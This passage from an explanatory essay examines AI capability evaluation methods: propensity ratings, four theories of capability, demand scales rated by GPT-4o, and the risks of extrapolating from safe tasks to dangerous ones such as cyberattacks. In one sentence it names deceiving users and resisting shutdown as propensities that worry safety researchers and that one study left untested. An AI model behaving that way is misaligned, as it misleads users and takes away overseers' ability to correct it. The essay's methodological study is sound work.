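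On six benchmarks that weren't designed to test propensities, adding three propensity ratings made almost no difference when the predictor had trained on questions from the same benchmarks. When it predicted results on a benchmark it hadn't seen, the ratings raised AUROC by a small but statistically significant 0.019 on average, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. A gain of 0.019 means that out of 1,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the predictor ranks about 19 more pairs correctly.

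As in the earlier study, the predictors used ratings of the questions, not the models' measured propensities, so the gain doesn't show that a measured θ carries over to new tasks. The two studies also share several authors, so the second isn't an independent replication of the scales. The second study also didn't test the propensities that worry safety researchers most, such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents that work on long tasks or with people, but they leave that to future work.

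### The same answers under four theories

Fitting any of these curves requires an assumption about how capability produces answers. Jo and Wilson call this a *theory of capability* and argue that evaluators rely on one whether or not they state it.

An evaluator who reports an average score is using *classical test theory*, in which every question counts equally. *Item response theory* also accounts for the difficulty of the questions. A *cognitive diagnostic model* lists separate skills and specifies which each question requires. To solve 3 + 4 − 1, for example, a test-taker needs both addition and subtraction, though they may slip despite having both skills or guess correctly with neither. A *Bayesian network* adds links between the skills, so that weakness in one can help explain weakness in another.

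Jo and Wilson applied all four theories to the answers of seven openly available models on eight tasks, with many phrasings of each prompt. Classical test theory and item response theory ranked the models in much the same order. But one Qwen model was as accurate at spotting sarcasm as it was at saying whether any of the words in a list belonged to a given category, and item response theory gave it a lower ability on the sarcasm task because those questions were easier.

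The estimates from the two theories with separate skills differed more. The models did badly at recommending films, a task that Jo and Wilson had linked to social reasoning. The cognitive diagnostic model could account for these failures only by lowering its estimate of social reasoning. The Bayesian network also included world knowledge, which could explain some of the failures, so its estimates of social reasoning were much higher. Both analyses used the same answers from the models. Someone who read only the first analysis might have tried to improve the models' social reasoning when they mainly lacked knowledge about films.

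An evaluator could test the two explanations by telling the models about the films before asking for recommendations. If the recommendations were then much better, missing knowledge would be the more likely cause.

To make such assumptions visible, Jo and Wilson propose that evaluators publish an *Evaluation Card* with their results. The card would cover what a higher score means, what skills the tasks involve, which sources of variation the evaluator averaged over or held fixed, and whether the conclusions hold under other plausible theories.

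For the test of multi-step problems, the evaluator could write that a higher midpoint means the model can handle longer problems, and that she treats the number of steps as the only demand. She could add that she averaged over several wordings but kept the tools and effort fixed. For the last part, she might replace the logistic curve with one based on the normal distribution. If both curves pass through 88% at four steps and 12% at eight, both give 50% at six, so the buyer's estimate of 69% doesn't change. But at twelve steps, the logistic curve gives a success rate of 0.25% and the other gives 0.02%, or about 25 and 2 successes in 10,000 attempts.

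Developers might object that they need quick, standard scores to compare versions of a model and have no time for theories. Jo and Wilson accept that simple benchmarks are legitimate for this purpose. They worry that people later reuse the scores as evidence of general progress or safety without checking the assumptions behind them.

### When the evaluator picks the wrong demand

A response curve can fit well even if the evaluator has misidentified what makes the task hard. Suppose her eight-step problems were also twice as long as her four-step ones. Either text length or the number of steps could then explain the results. To separate the two, she could pad some four-step problems with filler that adds no steps until they are as long as the eight-step ones. If only steps matter, the model should still solve 88% of them, and if only length matters, it should solve 12%.

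Existing benchmarks rarely separate demands this cleanly. In Zhou and colleagues' collection, the ratings for forming new concepts and for logical reasoning correlate above 0.8. They also report in the preprint that six of the scales predict success about as well as the full set, so accurate predictions can't establish that there are 18 separate capabilities. In the supplement, they acknowledge that every classification of capabilities reflects a culture.

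Zhou and colleagues can reply that their list is a hypothesis and that they compared it with others. Two rival classifications, including one that teachers use for learning goals, predicted the results less well. Other researchers can also add scales, and will need to, because the current set leaves out images and robotics and only partly covers navigation. This is a good defence of the method as long as people keep testing it on tasks that differ from those used to develop it, because an omitted demand will go unnoticed if it hardly varies in the test set.

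### Language models as judges of difficulty

Another problem is that GPT-4o, which rated the questions, was also one of the 15 models tested. If it rates questions as more demanding when it struggles to follow them, its ratings partly measure its own failures. That would bring back the circularity that measuring demands separately is meant to avoid. GPT-4o was in fact the most predictable of the 15 models, with an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks.

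But the effect can't be large, since the figure for Llama-3.1-405B was 0.87. The agreement with human raters also suggests that GPT-4o was not simply reporting its own difficulties. This evidence is weaker for questions that neither GPT-4o nor the human raters could solve, because they might all misjudge what a solution requires.

Replacing GPT-4o with a better annotator might improve the ratings, as Zhou and colleagues expect, but it could also shift the scale. If the new annotator rates many old level-4 questions as level 3, a model with the same answers will receive a lower ability score. Evaluators would have to re-rate the old questions with the new annotator before comparing new profiles with old ones.

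### Human scales and dangerous tasks

The scales might not suit machines, because the levels refer to how many people could answer. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 did about as well on mathematics problems that people found hard as on those they found easy. Its response curve against human difficulty would have been nearly flat, with no useful midpoint.

Plotting the curve at least lets an evaluator see this problem, which a single score would hide. Among Zhou and colleagues' 15 models, success generally fell as demands rose. The curves were steep for some scales, such as finding details in a text, and flattest for knowledge of the social sciences. The human-based levels therefore work reasonably well for these language models, though better on some scales than on others. A future system with a different design could have a different pattern.

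The scales are least reliable at the high levels, where safety researchers need them most. The preprint proposes a second set of rubrics, for levels 5 to 10, to measure stronger models. Level 10, as the supplement defines it, would refer to a group of ten billion people, more than are alive today. Researchers could not check that level against human performance, so they would need some other basis for extending the scale.

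Zhou and colleagues tested their predictions on benchmarks left out of training, but these were safe questions of a familiar kind. Using a model's results on harmless tasks to predict whether it could carry out a cyberattack is a much larger extrapolation. As the example of the twelve-step problems shows, two curves that agree everywhere an evaluator has tested can differ tenfold beyond that range. That difference matters because an attacker may need only one success in thousands of attempts.

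Evaluators can test this kind of extrapolation on safe tasks. They could fit a curve to results on problems of up to eight steps, predict the results for ten and twelve, and then check the predictions. If the predictions go wrong two steps beyond the data, nobody should rely on them for a dangerous task that is further away. Accurate predictions would justify more confidence, but only if the dangerous task is hard for the same reasons as the safe ones. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* expresses hope that extending the scales to propensities could help researchers test alignment and control methods, but its writer co-authored the scales and warns of probably being biased.

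### Does a good curve identify a cause?

The preprint and the published paper both claim that comparing abilities with demands gives causal explanations. The published paper uses the example of the DeepSeek model, which has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues argue that if that ability fell to 3, the model's score on GSM8K would hardly change, but if it fell to 1, the score would drop sharply. They did not test these predictions by changing the model's ability. They compared existing questions that differ in many ways, so their curves show which demands accompany failure but may not show which ones cause it.

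An evaluator gets better evidence of a cause by changing one feature and keeping the others fixed, as researchers do when they pad problems, or when they edit prompts to investigate a model's motives. If the model fails more often with extra steps but not with padding, she has good reason to say that the extra steps cause the failures. She still doesn't know what happens inside the network. To fix the failures, a developer needs to know, for example, whether the model loses track of intermediate results or chooses the wrong operation more often as a problem goes on.

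Many users don't need to know what a model's score depends on, but this matters once their work changes. A buyer who knows only that a model gets 69% of her current problems right can't tell how well it will do on longer ones. If she knows how success falls with the number of steps, she can estimate this and check the estimate on a few of the new problems. Jo and Wilson discuss the view that a benchmark should predict real outcomes, such as failures after release, even if nobody can interpret the score. They agree that success in use is the final test, but think an explicit theory makes it clearer what the benchmark predicts.

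Explaining a failure by what the task demands also avoids the circularity of explaining it by a low score. Suppose an evaluator says a model failed because the problem has nine steps and the model rarely solves problems with more than six. Someone counted those nine steps before the model answered, so the explanation doesn't just restate the failure. The explanation could still be wrong, and the evaluator can test it by cutting the problem to four steps and asking again.
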